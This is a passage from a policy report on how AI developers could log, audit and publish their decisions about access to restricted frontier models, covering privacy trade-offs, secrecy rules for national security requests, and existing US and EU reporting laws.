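The last figure leaves out the time judges need to send in their shares. Splitting the work between judges and appeals courts made the system much faster, since a version in which all judges took part equally needed nearly eight minutes for only 300 judges. Harder questions, such as how many courts issued more than ten orders for Google's data, took tens of minutes in large tests. The tests used random data and simulated every participant on the same machine, so they are weak evidence of how the system would handle slow networks or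 judges who forget to take part. Still, computing time is unlikely to stop an AI developer from using this approach, since 2,000 access decisions would take about 67 hours at two minutes per proof.

The secret random data used to create the system's keys would let anyone who kept it prove false statements. The design therefore has several institutions generate the keys together, which is safe if at least one of them destroys its part of the secret data. Secrecy may also have to last for decades. Some types of commitment keep their contents secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, and Frankle and colleagues suggest such guarantees for national security.

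For AI access, the official who gives an instruction could take the judge's place. The government would post a commitment to each instruction, and a developer that blamed a refusal on the government would prove that the refusal matched one of these commitments. Officials could then expose a developer that invented an instruction, and a developer could expose officials who failed to post one. Several developers could also publish a joint total of the refusals that officials had ordered. With only two developers, each could subtract its own number to find the other's, and even a total from five would need careful handling.

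Collusion is harder to deal with. If the police and a company both want to hide a request, they can post nothing, or post false entries that agree with each other. Frankle and colleagues accept that no technology can force a log to match the real world, and rely on judges to ask for the log entries when the data is used as evidence at trial. But AI access decisions rarely end in a trial. A developer and a government that both wanted to hide an instruction could leave it out of the log, and every proof would still verify.

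### Comparing the log with accounts, permissions and bills

An executive who wants to give a friend's company access can email the engineer who sets account permissions and never create a log entry, which is easier than falsifying the log. To find such grants, an auditor can compare the log with records that other people keep for other purposes.

| Other record | What it should match | What a mismatch may mean |
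|---|---|---|
| Account permissions | A current approval for every account with the tier | An informal grant, or access that outlived its expiry date |
| Usage meters | An approved organisation for all use of the tier | Shared logins or unrecorded use by staff |
| Bills and free credits | The same organisations | Access through a partner or another product |
| Application forms and identity checks | An entry for every request | Missing refusals, or forms that applicants never finished |
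| Messages between reviewers, executives and officials | The fields for outside instructions and decision-maker | Someone else made the decision |

Suppose Fir's permission system shows 212 organisations with top-tier access on 30 June, and its log contains 200 current approvals. The auditor finds 196 organisations in both. Four have an approval but no access, perhaps because they never switched it on. Another 16 have access but no approval in the log. Nine of these joined by invitation before the log existed, three are accounts for Fir's own staff, and two are subsidiaries of approved companies. The last two got access after an executive's email. These two are less than 1% of the 212 and would have no visible effect on any published figure, but they are the best evidence of favouritism in the audit.

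Each source has gaps. Bills miss organisations that use free credits, so meters are more reliable. Cloud companies that resell a model may keep their own permissions, which the auditor would also need. If a model runs inside another product, as Mythos 5 does in Claude Security, the bill may list only the product. The auditor also has to compare the exact figures, before the developer rounds them or adds noise to protect privacy (differential privacy).

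Refusals leave fewer traces because a refused applicant has no permissions or bills, so records held outside the developer are especially valuable. OpenAI verifies businesses through an outside company, Persona, which presumably has its own count. If such a company had checked 1,300 applicants and the developer's log contained 1,150, the auditor would ask about the other 150, though many of them might have given up halfway through applying.

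An auditor should also compare the dates in the log with those in the permission system, because a tamper-evident log prevents Fir from back-dating an entry but not from writing it late. If the permission system switched on a company's access on 2 May and the approval entered the log on 20 May, somebody probably granted access first and found the reasons afterwards.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) classify checks of access controls and logging as system-level audits. They expect that ordinary IT and security auditors could do much of this work, and that the findings would stay valid for longer than tests of a model's behaviour, because these controls change more slowly than models. In December 2025 they found little evidence that independent checks of AI developers went beyond narrow technical questions to organisation-wide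 controls. They also warn that showing auditors more technical detail improves assurance but increases security risk, and they discuss tiered access, time limits and controlled rooms as ways to reduce that risk. Who appoints the auditors and what they may see are matters for reporting rules.

Matching records can show that a decision took place, but the recorded reason may still be false. To test reasons, an auditor must check whether the evidence in the files supports the reason code. Random sampling works well for common errors but often misses rare, deliberate ones. If three of Fir's 1,000 records contain a false reason, an auditor who reads 50 random files has about a 14% chance of seeing any of them. It makes more sense to read every refusal of a competitor or public critic, every decision that an executive changed, and a random sample of the rest.

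The file may still contain only what a reviewer wrote after an unrecorded phone call. The auditor can interview the reviewer, check call records and ask the government office for its own notes. If the reviewer and the office both deny the call and the stated reason is plausible, the decision will pass the audit.

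## Privacy and security costs of publication

An auditor can read a developer's exact records in confidence, but publishing all of them could help attackers, expose applicants or give away a company's plans. Each of these harms takes several steps, so a developer can often prevent it by publishing a figure in a different form instead of withholding it. The table traces six harms at an invented developer called Hazel.

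| Published fact | What someone does with it | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A holder's name | Sends its staff fake login pages | A thief uses the restricted model |
| One refusal of a grid operator in a small country | Looks up the country's only grid operator | Attackers learn that its security may be weak |
| Fourteen holders among a country's banks in March and 15 in June | Notices which bank advertised for AI security staff in May | Outsiders learn who joined |
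| The number of applicants that fail each check | Picks a disguise that the checks seldom catch | A criminal group passes vetting |
| Separate tables by industry, country and team size | Finds the one company that fits all three | A holder loses its anonymity |
| An application to build the model into a product | Starts a competing product | The applicant loses its lead |

Individuals may face the greatest risk when reports publish small counts. If a report listed one individual applicant from a country that harasses security researchers, officials there might work out who it was. A count of two is hardly safer, because each applicant can subtract themselves from the total and learn about the other.

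Publishing the number of refusals for each reason can help attackers even if no applicant gets a detailed explanation. If 300 applicants fail an identity check and two fail a check on who owns the company, an attacker might decide that a shell company is the better disguise. That guess could be wrong, since perhaps few applicants had owners to hide, but the attacker can test it by submitting an application.

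### Holders as a weak point

Attackers could plausibly use a list of access holders to choose targets. How much the list would add to the danger depends on how people get hold of restricted models in practice.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the security risks of giving outsiders access into seven categories. They wrote it for RUSI, with support from Google, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The framework covers outside evaluators, not customers, but most customers on a restricted tier have the simplest kind of access it describes, which is sending the model questions and reading its answers. The table gives the framework's ratings for that kind of access, and the last column applies the categories to access reports.

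| Risk | Meaning | Rating | What an access report could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Copying the model, for example by training another on its answers | Medium | Names of holders with useful accounts |
| Capability reconstruction | Learning enough about its development to build a similar one | Low | Almost nothing |
| Model manipulation | Altering the model itself | Not applicable | Nothing |
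| Jailbreak | Getting around the safeguards | High | Little, unless the report describes them |
| Accidental exposure | Revealing sensitive information by mistake | Low | A badly redacted table |
| Credential compromise | Using an approved user's stolen login | Medium | Names of holders |
| Access persistence | Access that outlasts its authorisation | Medium | Names of holders with idle accounts |

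Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They single out the last two risks because stolen or forgotten logins make every other risk worse. They recommend countering stolen logins with measures that don't depend on hiding who has access: hardware security keys, minimal permissions, monitoring for unusual activity and a security assessment before anyone gets access.

The best-known breach of a restricted tier became public on 21 April, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location from facts about Anthropic's past practices, which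 hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the access went further.

The incident is poor evidence against publishing holders' names. Anthropic named eleven outside partners that same day, but nothing in the reports suggests that the group used the list or attacked a partner. It got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers. The incident does show that a restricted model has weak points outside the developer, and that facts which are harmless separately can be harmful together. Knowing how a company usually sets up its systems is of little use to most people, but it was enough for someone who already had a contractor's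 access.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. If 2,000 people had access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a leak within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 86%. If a public list raised each person's risk by a tenth, the chance would rise to 89%, and if it doubled that risk, to 98%. Nobody has measured the effect of a list, but under these assumptions the number of users matters more than whether outsiders know their employers.

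Lindner also concluded, without offering evidence, that China must already have the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports only one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, an attempt at illicit distillation. This is only mildly reassuring, because the company included just the most notable cases it had detected.

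A list would also reveal less than it seems to, because many of the access holders have already been named by the press or have identified themselves. Hiding Microsoft's name, for example, would protect almost nobody. The extra risk falls mainly on holders that an attacker would not have guessed, such as a small water company with a weak security team, so those are good candidates for anonymity.

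### What it costs to hide a number

The simplest defence is suppression, which means leaving out small counts. Suppose Hazel hides any count below five, and has refused 62 security firms, 31 hospitals and four competitors, 97 in total. If it hides only the competitor count, anyone can recover it by subtracting 62 and 31 from 97, so Hazel has to hide a second figure too. If it also hides the hospital count, outsiders can still work out that the two groups add up to 35 and that between 31 and 35 hospitals were refused.

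Suppressing small counts can hide decisions about competitors and critics, which are often small groups and might be where drift appears first. A developer could also abuse suppression by splitting a group into smaller categories. If it refused 12 competitors, it could divide them into four chip makers, four model developers and four cloud companies, making each count small enough to suppress.

Banding replaces a count with a range, which protects small numbers well but leaves rates too imprecise to be useful. If Hazel reports 100–199 applicants and 0–99 approvals, its grant rate could be anything from 0% to 99%. Narrower bands make rates more precise, but a count at the edge of a band can still reveal a single applicant when it moves into the next band.

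Reporting broad categories, such as "Europe" instead of a country or "infrastructure" instead of electricity, makes individual access holders harder to identify. This loses little useful information when the differences between the merged groups are barely relevant to the question being studied. Merging Portuguese and Spanish banks does not make favouritism towards rich customers harder to detect, but merging competitors with other software companies could hide unfair treatment of competitors.

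Delay works best for secrets that lose their value over time. A product plan is no longer secret after the launch, so a six-month delay may be all an applicant needs. A long delay does far more harm in a fast-moving field. Suppose Hazel publishes annual figures one year after the year ends. A refusal on 1 January 2027 would stay unpublished until the end of 2028. At Anthropic's recent pace, a developer would release about ten models in that time, and the refused organisation could have missed all of them.

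### Differential privacy with numbers

Differential privacy adds random noise to a figure before publication. Unlike the other defences, it comes with a mathematical guarantee, which holds whatever else an attacker knows. Any given result is at most e^ε times as likely with a particular applicant in the data as without that applicant, where e is about 2.718 and the publisher chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller epsilon gives more privacy but requires more noise.

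With an epsilon of 0.5, the multiple is about 1.65. If an attacker thought there was a 10% chance that a certain bank had applied, the published figure could raise that estimate to 15.5% at most. An attacker who started at 50% could reach 62%.

The usual method for counts draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its width is the most that one applicant can change the count, divided by epsilon. Here, that is 1/0.5 = 2. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/2), which is about 5% when t is 6, so the published figure is within about six of the true count 95% of the time.

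| True count | Usual range of the published figure | Error as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1,594 to 1,606 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 94 to 106 | 6% |
| 20 | 14 to 26 | 30% |
| 3 | −3 to 9 | 200% |

The noise barely distorts a count of 1,600 but makes a count of three unreliable, though it protects each applicant equally in both cases. Hazel could publish negative counts as zero without weakening the privacy guarantee.

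Comparing two periods is harder because both figures contain noise. If nothing has changed, they will differ by eight or more about 5% of the time. A rise from three to eight in the number of competitors refused access would therefore be hard to tell from noise, while a rise from 30 to 80 would be obvious.

The noise also has to account for everything Hazel publishes about an applicant. Suppose it publishes four tables, on outcomes, reasons, waiting times and appeals, and gives each an epsilon of 0.5. An applicant that appears in all four has a total epsilon of 2, and the multiple grows from 1.65 to about 7.4. To keep the total at 0.5, Hazel would have to give each table 0.125, and the usual error would grow from six to 24. The epsilons of successive reports add up in the same way if the reports count the same holders again. Hazel can avoid much of this accumulation by covering each cohort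 of applicants in a single report.

The calculation assumes that one applicant changes a count by one. If a corporation applies through ten subsidiaries, hiding the whole corporation requires ten times as much noise, and the typical error becomes 60. The method also does not hide facts about a whole group. If almost every large bank in a country is a holder, a noisy count will still show it.

A dishonest developer could pass off a convenient error as random noise. An auditor who sees the exact count can prevent this if the developer commits to its random numbers before it knows the results.

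The next table compares the defences on two cases. Approvals of competitors fall from 80 of 100 to 20 of 100 in the first case, and from 4 of 5 to 1 of 5 in the second.

| Defence | Fall from 80 to 20 | Fall from 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | Visible | Visible, but could be chance |
| Suppression below five | Visible | Hidden |
| Bands of 100 | Hidden, since both are 0–99 | Hidden |
| Bands of 25 | Visible, from 75–99 to 0–24 | Hidden |
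| Merging with 900 others, steadily approved at 85% | Faint, from 845 to 785 of 1,000 | Hidden |
| One-year delay | Visible, but late | Visible, but late |
| Laplace noise, epsilon 0.5 | Visible | Hidden |

Bands of 100 do worst here because they hide a sharp change in a fairly large group, which noise and bands of 25 both reveal. For the group of five, only delay preserves any evidence, but it eventually exposes the applicants.

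### Reporting on national security requests

American companies have for years published figures, given as ranges, on a much more secret subject, the government's demands for their users' data in national security cases. The FBI can demand basic account information with a national security letter, and the government can get orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) for other data, including the content of messages. Even the number of such demands was classified until 2014, when the government relaxed the rules after Edward Snowden's leaks. Congress wrote the new rules into law in 2015.

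A company that is under a secrecy order may choose one of four formats, which the US Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2019) sets out:

| Frequency | Bands | Breakdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 1,000 | Letters, content orders and other orders, with some detail on legal powers | 180 days for FISA orders |
| Twice a year | 500 | Letters, content orders and other orders | 180 days for FISA orders |
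| Twice a year | 250 | One combined total | None, covers the previous 180 days |
| Once a year | 100 | One combined total | One year |

To report in narrower bands, a company must publish less detail and, for the narrowest bands, publish later. The first two formats also require it to wait 540 days before counting the first FISA order for a new product, so that nobody can tell when the government began to watch that product's users. The four formats were still in force in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders*.

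Every format starts at zero, so a company that received no demands can't say so. For example, Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* states, after a one-year delay, that the company received 0–99 national security demands aimed at 0–99 accounts in 2024. The same document gives exact counts for ordinary requests, even when they are tiny, so the company evidently does not regard every small count as dangerous. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two demands for content, which covered eight accounts, and 20 for other account data. It provided data in response to seven of those 20.

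Twitter tried to publish more in April 2014, when it sent the FBI a draft report with exact numbers, including zeros, and alternative ranges such as 1–99 and 1–24. The FBI refused, though it let Twitter say that the demands affected an "infinitesimally small percentage" of users. Twitter sued, and almost nine years after sending the draft it lost its appeal in the Ninth Circuit (*Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, 2023). The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

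The FBI argued that detailed counts would show foreign adversaries which services the government was watching. Adversaries could take a rise as a sign of growing interest in a platform, and a zero as a sign that it was safe to talk there. The FBI also argued that if Twitter won, other companies would publish similar figures, which together would give a full picture of the government's surveillance. The judges applied the strictest constitutional test to the restriction and upheld it. They relied mainly on classified statements that Twitter's lawyer could not read, even though he had passed a background check. EFF, a digital rights group, called the opinion "disappointing, dangerous".

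The FBI's argument applies poorly to most access decisions. Surveillance depends on the target not knowing about it, but access holders know they have access, and some announce it in press releases. The argument is stronger for a government body that uses a restricted model in secret operations, because a sudden rise in the number of intelligence agencies in an access tier might reveal something useful to an adversary.

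The court also stressed that Twitter wanted to reveal information the government had given it in confidence. A list of partners that officials helped to choose might be information of that kind, but a developer's own decision to refuse a competitor is not. So the ruling gives the government little basis for banning a report on a developer's decisions, and a better basis for keeping government instructions secret.

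### The dispute over the unpublished framework

The US government has withheld its entire August framework for reviewing frontier models from the public, including any rules on who gets early access. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), classifies only the process for testing models' cyber abilities. It calls for a framework that lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", and neither requires nor forbids publication.

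There is a clear security case for keeping the tests secret. A hostile state that knew them could learn which abilities American officials can detect, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret for national security, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. A spokesperson also defended withholding material on grounds of discretion rather than security, saying the government would not "broadcast" it to everyone just because it was unclassified.

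In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute pointed out that the public can't judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who is shaping the framework. On 9 September, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, 28 organisations from left and right asked the president to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

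The letter also argues that sharing a framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. A company that has read the rules can work out early whether they cover its next model and prepare for the review during training. Without access to the rules, a developer may find out late and lose weeks. It also doesn't know what to object to, while companies that have read the rules can lobby to change them.

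The size of this advantage is unclear. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies, but Forlini's sources said that several smaller companies attended the August meeting alongside Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The order envisages developers asking the government whether their model is covered, which would help a newcomer that knows whom to contact. The framework is also voluntary and reportedly leaves out open models. The advantage is probably real for a small developer of closed models with strong cyber abilities, but slight for most others.

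Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the non-profit filed on 1 September, after requesting the records under the Freedom of Information Act in August. In its complaint, Protect Democracy wrote that the value of the records is "measured in weeks", because Congress was about to decide on related legislation and new models were already going through the review.

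On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages, and that it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include the seven-page framework itself. The government cited exemptions for classified information, for material that another law protects, and for internal deliberations. The exemption for deliberations does not fit well with a finished document that officials have discussed with companies. The exemption for classified information could justify withholding a passage about the tests, but it is hard to believe that nothing in the seven pages, not even the procedure for choosing partners, could be published without harm.

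### Three layers of disclosure

Much of this conflict comes from treating publication as all or nothing. A developer could instead sort its data by who may see it:

| Layer | Data | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Criteria; outcomes, waits, broad refusal codes and overturn rates for each tier; number of holders; time gaps between tiers | Noise on all counts, twice a year; names only with consent |
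| Vetted researchers | Individual decisions without names, with applicant type, dates, tier and reason code | Secure computers; someone checks results before they leave |
| Auditor only | Names, financial ties, evidence files, exact counts, instructions from officials | Confidentiality duty; security clearance where needed |

National statistics offices already use something like the middle layer to let approved researchers study tax or health records. The controls that Hurel and colleagues propose for evaluators would suit these researchers too, especially logins that expire when a project ends.

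Here is how the public layer would handle the six harms:

| Harm | Protection | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A named holder becomes a target | The holder decides whether to appear | The press may name it anyway |
| A small count identifies an applicant | Noise of about six either way | An attacker with good prior information learns slightly more |
| Two reports reveal who joined | One newcomer disappears in the noise | A large group of newcomers still shows |
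| Refusal reasons reveal thresholds | Five broad codes, with no figures for single checks | Attackers can still learn by applying |
| Facts combine | Few breakdowns and one epsilon for all of them | The developer can't control facts from other sources |
| Plans leak | Six months' delay for product applications | Longer projects may still be secret |

Some useful figures would have to change. For example, the age of the oldest open case describes a single applicant, so the developer should instead publish a noisy count of requests open for more than 90 days. The developer would give the exact ages to the researchers.

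The scheme works well for large groups. If Hazel's approvals of competitors fell from 80 to 20 out of 100, the public would see it, even with the extra noise that four tables need. But if five competitors applied for the top tier and Hazel refused all five, the public figures would show nothing unusual. A researcher could find the pattern and compare the five with similar applicants. An auditor could read the five files and report whether the refusals followed the published criteria, without naming the applicants. For the smallest and most powerful tiers, the public would therefore have to trust a researcher's or auditor's reading of the evidence.

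Who chooses the researchers therefore matters. If Hazel chooses them, it can turn away its critics, and the scheme creates another access decision open to the same favouritism. It would be better for a university consortium or a public statistics office to choose them and publish its own criteria and refusal figures.

The auditor's file has a different problem because it puts every name and weakness in one place. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes a similar worry about the government's plans for handling software flaws, where a single platform of sensitive disclosures could become a target. Auditors can avoid making a second copy by working on the developer's own systems and taking away only their findings. They would then depend on the developer for complete records, so they would need outside evidence, such as applicants' receipts and the identity checker's count, to detect anything missing.

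## Reporting duties and the quality of the data they produce

An auditor can check access figures only if the developer keeps them, and none of the main AI laws and agreements in the United States and the EU appears to require developers to count their access decisions. These laws and agreements do require large developers to disclose a good deal about their models, mostly about catastrophic risk, but a developer could comply with all of them without revealing how many organisations it had refused access.

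### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern for the other two states' laws. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

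The law also requires a "transparency report", but here the term means a single document published for each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release, rather than a regular series of figures. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, lists the contents, such as the release date, the intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Anthropic could meet the requirement on restrictions by stating that Fable blocks exploit writing. Because the document is due by release, it can't cover refusals, waiting times or appeals that happen afterwards.

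A limited release can trigger the duty too. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, even if only 50 partners receive it. But the duty does not apply if the main purpose of the release is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer might call a preview an evaluation and delay its report. That label would be hard to defend for a scheme like Project Glasswing, whose members mostly used the model to scan their own systems.

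SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Unauthorised access counts as one only if it involves the model's weights and results in death or injury. The April breach, in which members of an online forum used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, would almost certainly not have qualified.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the definitions, thresholds and structure of both SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. New York's law therefore very likely has the same gap on access decisions.

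Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, and a first violation of the law can cost up to $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, would have the auditor check whether the developer published its framework and model documents, followed the framework, and has adequate internal controls. These duties would not lead the auditor to examine whether the developer treats competitors fairly, unless the developer's framework contains a rule about it.

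SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and forbids materially false statements about its compliance. If a large developer wrote into its framework that it would judge competitors by the same criteria as everyone else and publish grant rates twice a year, it would have to keep those promises. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could check whether it did.

This route has several weaknesses. The framework is about catastrophic risk, so Ivy's lawyers could argue that a promise about fairness does not belong in it. Ivy could also delete the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. And the law binds developers only to what they have written, so they have a reason to write as little as possible about access.

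### The EU, the White House Accord and Congress

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their acceptable use policies, release dates and methods of distribution, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists staged access among the safety measures a developer may choose, for example by limiting a model to vetted users at first. A developer that signs the code describes its safety measures in a report to the AI Office. The AI Office could therefore learn why a restricted tier exists, but neither text requires developers to publish how many users they admitted to it.

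The White House Accord is weaker still, because it is voluntary. President Trump and six companies signed it in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Due by | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A safety monitoring team of its own; a contract with an outside auditor; a dated plan for technical safety controls |
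| 31 January 2027 | Basic company standards for the controls; a compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) |

None of the five covers access figures, and the auditors have no deadline. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that company boards would independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). A board could learn from such a report that executives were giving access to their friends' companies, but the public would not.

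The list also sets no qualifications for the auditors. Avani Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, sees a large loophole in the Accord's audits, and her article includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair, though her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules. The companies could still use the standards due in January to require a written record of every access decision and of every exception an executive makes. These records would take little work to keep and would give the new auditors something to check.

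*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards. None of these provisions is a duty to report access figures. But the power to block models would make the government responsible for more access decisions, which makes it more important for officials to report the decisions they make.

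### Who reports when officials choose the holders

Here is how the existing rules compare:

| Rule | Force | What it covers on access | Count of access decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding | General restrictions on each model | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | Same basic template | Very likely none |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | General restrictions, plus a check on the developer's own framework | None in the model report or the audit |
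| EU AI Act and code | Act binding, code voluntary | Use policies, distribution and staged access, mainly for the regulator | None |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing specific in the December commitments | None |

All of these duties fall on developers. If officials remove a company from a partner list, the developer can report that the company has no access but may not know why. Only the officials could report the reason, and a state legislature has little power to make federal officials do so. The public's main tool is still the Freedom of Information Act, under which the government has so far withheld its whole framework.

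A useful government report would state how many organisations officials considered, approved and refused for each restricted tier, which legal power they used, and how often they overruled a developer. The last two items matter most while the system is officially voluntary, because it would be hard to keep calling it voluntary if the government reported that it had overruled developers 40 times and named no legal power for doing so.

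Hurel's commentary for RUSI calls for minimum disclosures and suggests questions that a transparency report could answer, such as whether the 30-day government preview of a new model is the minimum a security review needs or just the number the parties could agree on, and whether the government's access ends when the review does. Hurel also objects that "trusted partner" is not a level of access, because it describes an organisation's political standing and not what it may do with a model. A count of trusted partners would be nearly meaningless unless the report also included what those partners may do.

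Published criteria could also protect developers from the pressure that Hurel expects them to face when each negotiates alone. If every developer followed the same criteria, a company could cite them when officials asked it to drop a customer, and the officials would have to ask openly for an exception. This is plausible, though shared criteria might not deter a government willing to suspend a model for every foreign national.

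### Proposals closest to access reporting

Kembery and Reed proposed rules specifically for access decisions two years before the restricted tiers of 2026. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (2024), they found that developers' procedures were ad hoc and opaque. For example, OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who was trusted.

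The proposed remedy is a Responsible Access Policy. The developer would test what a model can do under different styles of access, such as chat, further training or a full download. It would assess the risks of different user groups and commit in advance to the conditions under which each group gains or loses each style of access. A grid called the Access Assessment Matrix would map access styles against user groups. The developer would also document the circumstances that would change each major decision.

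That last item is the most important one for an outsider trying to recognise drift, because when a limit has a stated end condition, the outsider can see whether it stays in place after the condition is met. Anthropic set such a condition in June when it called for "highly robust" safeguards, but the phrase was too vague to test.

The policy covers groups, though, and a fair rule for a group can hide unfair decisions about its members. The developer would need to add counts to the matrix. Here is part of one for Ivy, covering exploit writing:

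| Group | Published rule | Requests | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Closed until 1,000 hours of expert testing find no universal jailbreak | None accepted | None |
| Security firms | Open after identity and security checks | 300 | 240 |
| Competing AI developers | Same as security firms | 40 | 4 |

Ivy's published rule commits it to treating competitors the same as security firms, but it approved 4 of the 40 competitors (10%) and 80% of the security firms. If an auditor found that 30 of the competitors had passed both checks, Ivy would have broken its rule at least 26 times. Without the published rule, Ivy could reply that it had always meant to hold competitors to a higher standard.

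Kembery and Reed warn that a poorly implemented policy could reduce the appetite for legislation without improving decisions. All voluntary reporting carries this danger, including the kind this report describes.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a form for the reports, drawing on the successes and failures of social media companies' reports. One of its principles is that somebody other than the developer should specify what goes into a report. A developer that picks its own figures will tend to pick flattering ones, even without meaning to mislead.

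Ranking Digital Rights, a programme that scores technology companies on human rights, checks whether a company publishes the number of accounts it restricts for breaking its rules, broken down by rule. It has separate indicators for government demands to restrict accounts. Access reports should also separate the two, since people need to complain differently depending on whether a developer refused them on its own initiative or on an official's instructions. However, the indicators only concern people who already have accounts, so they would cover revoked access but not people who were never given access.

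### What voluntary disclosure has produced

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have graded AI companies' disclosures since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. Anthropic's score had fallen by five points and OpenAI's by 14.

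Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers replaced many indicators, added companies such as Alibaba and xAI, and collected the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, that did not submit reports. But some companies stopped publishing information they had published before, which no change in method can explain.

The score is only loosely related to access decisions. Many of the indicators concern training data, computing power and evaluations, so a company could score well while keeping every refusal secret. A more relevant finding is that companies disclose least about their training inputs and about how people use their models after release. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to fix many of these gaps. They also note that the five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all landed in the exact middle of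 the ranking, as if each wanted to avoid a bad score but saw no benefit in a good one. Companies that report voluntarily on access would probably also publish enough figures to avoid embarrassment while leaving out most of the damaging ones.

### What mandatory reporting has produced in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or restricts an account must usually give the user a statement of reasons. It must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. No AI developer has to report access decisions in this way, so the database is the best available evidence of the data a similar legal duty would produce.

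Three groups of researchers studied its first months:

| Study | Sample | Main finding on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023) | All 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms in the first 100 days | A remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, most of all from X |
| Drolsbach and Pröllochs, *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) | 156 million records over two months | X reported using no automation, while most decisions elsewhere were automated |
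| Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, *Automated Transparency* (2024) | 131 million records from November 2023 | The database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose |

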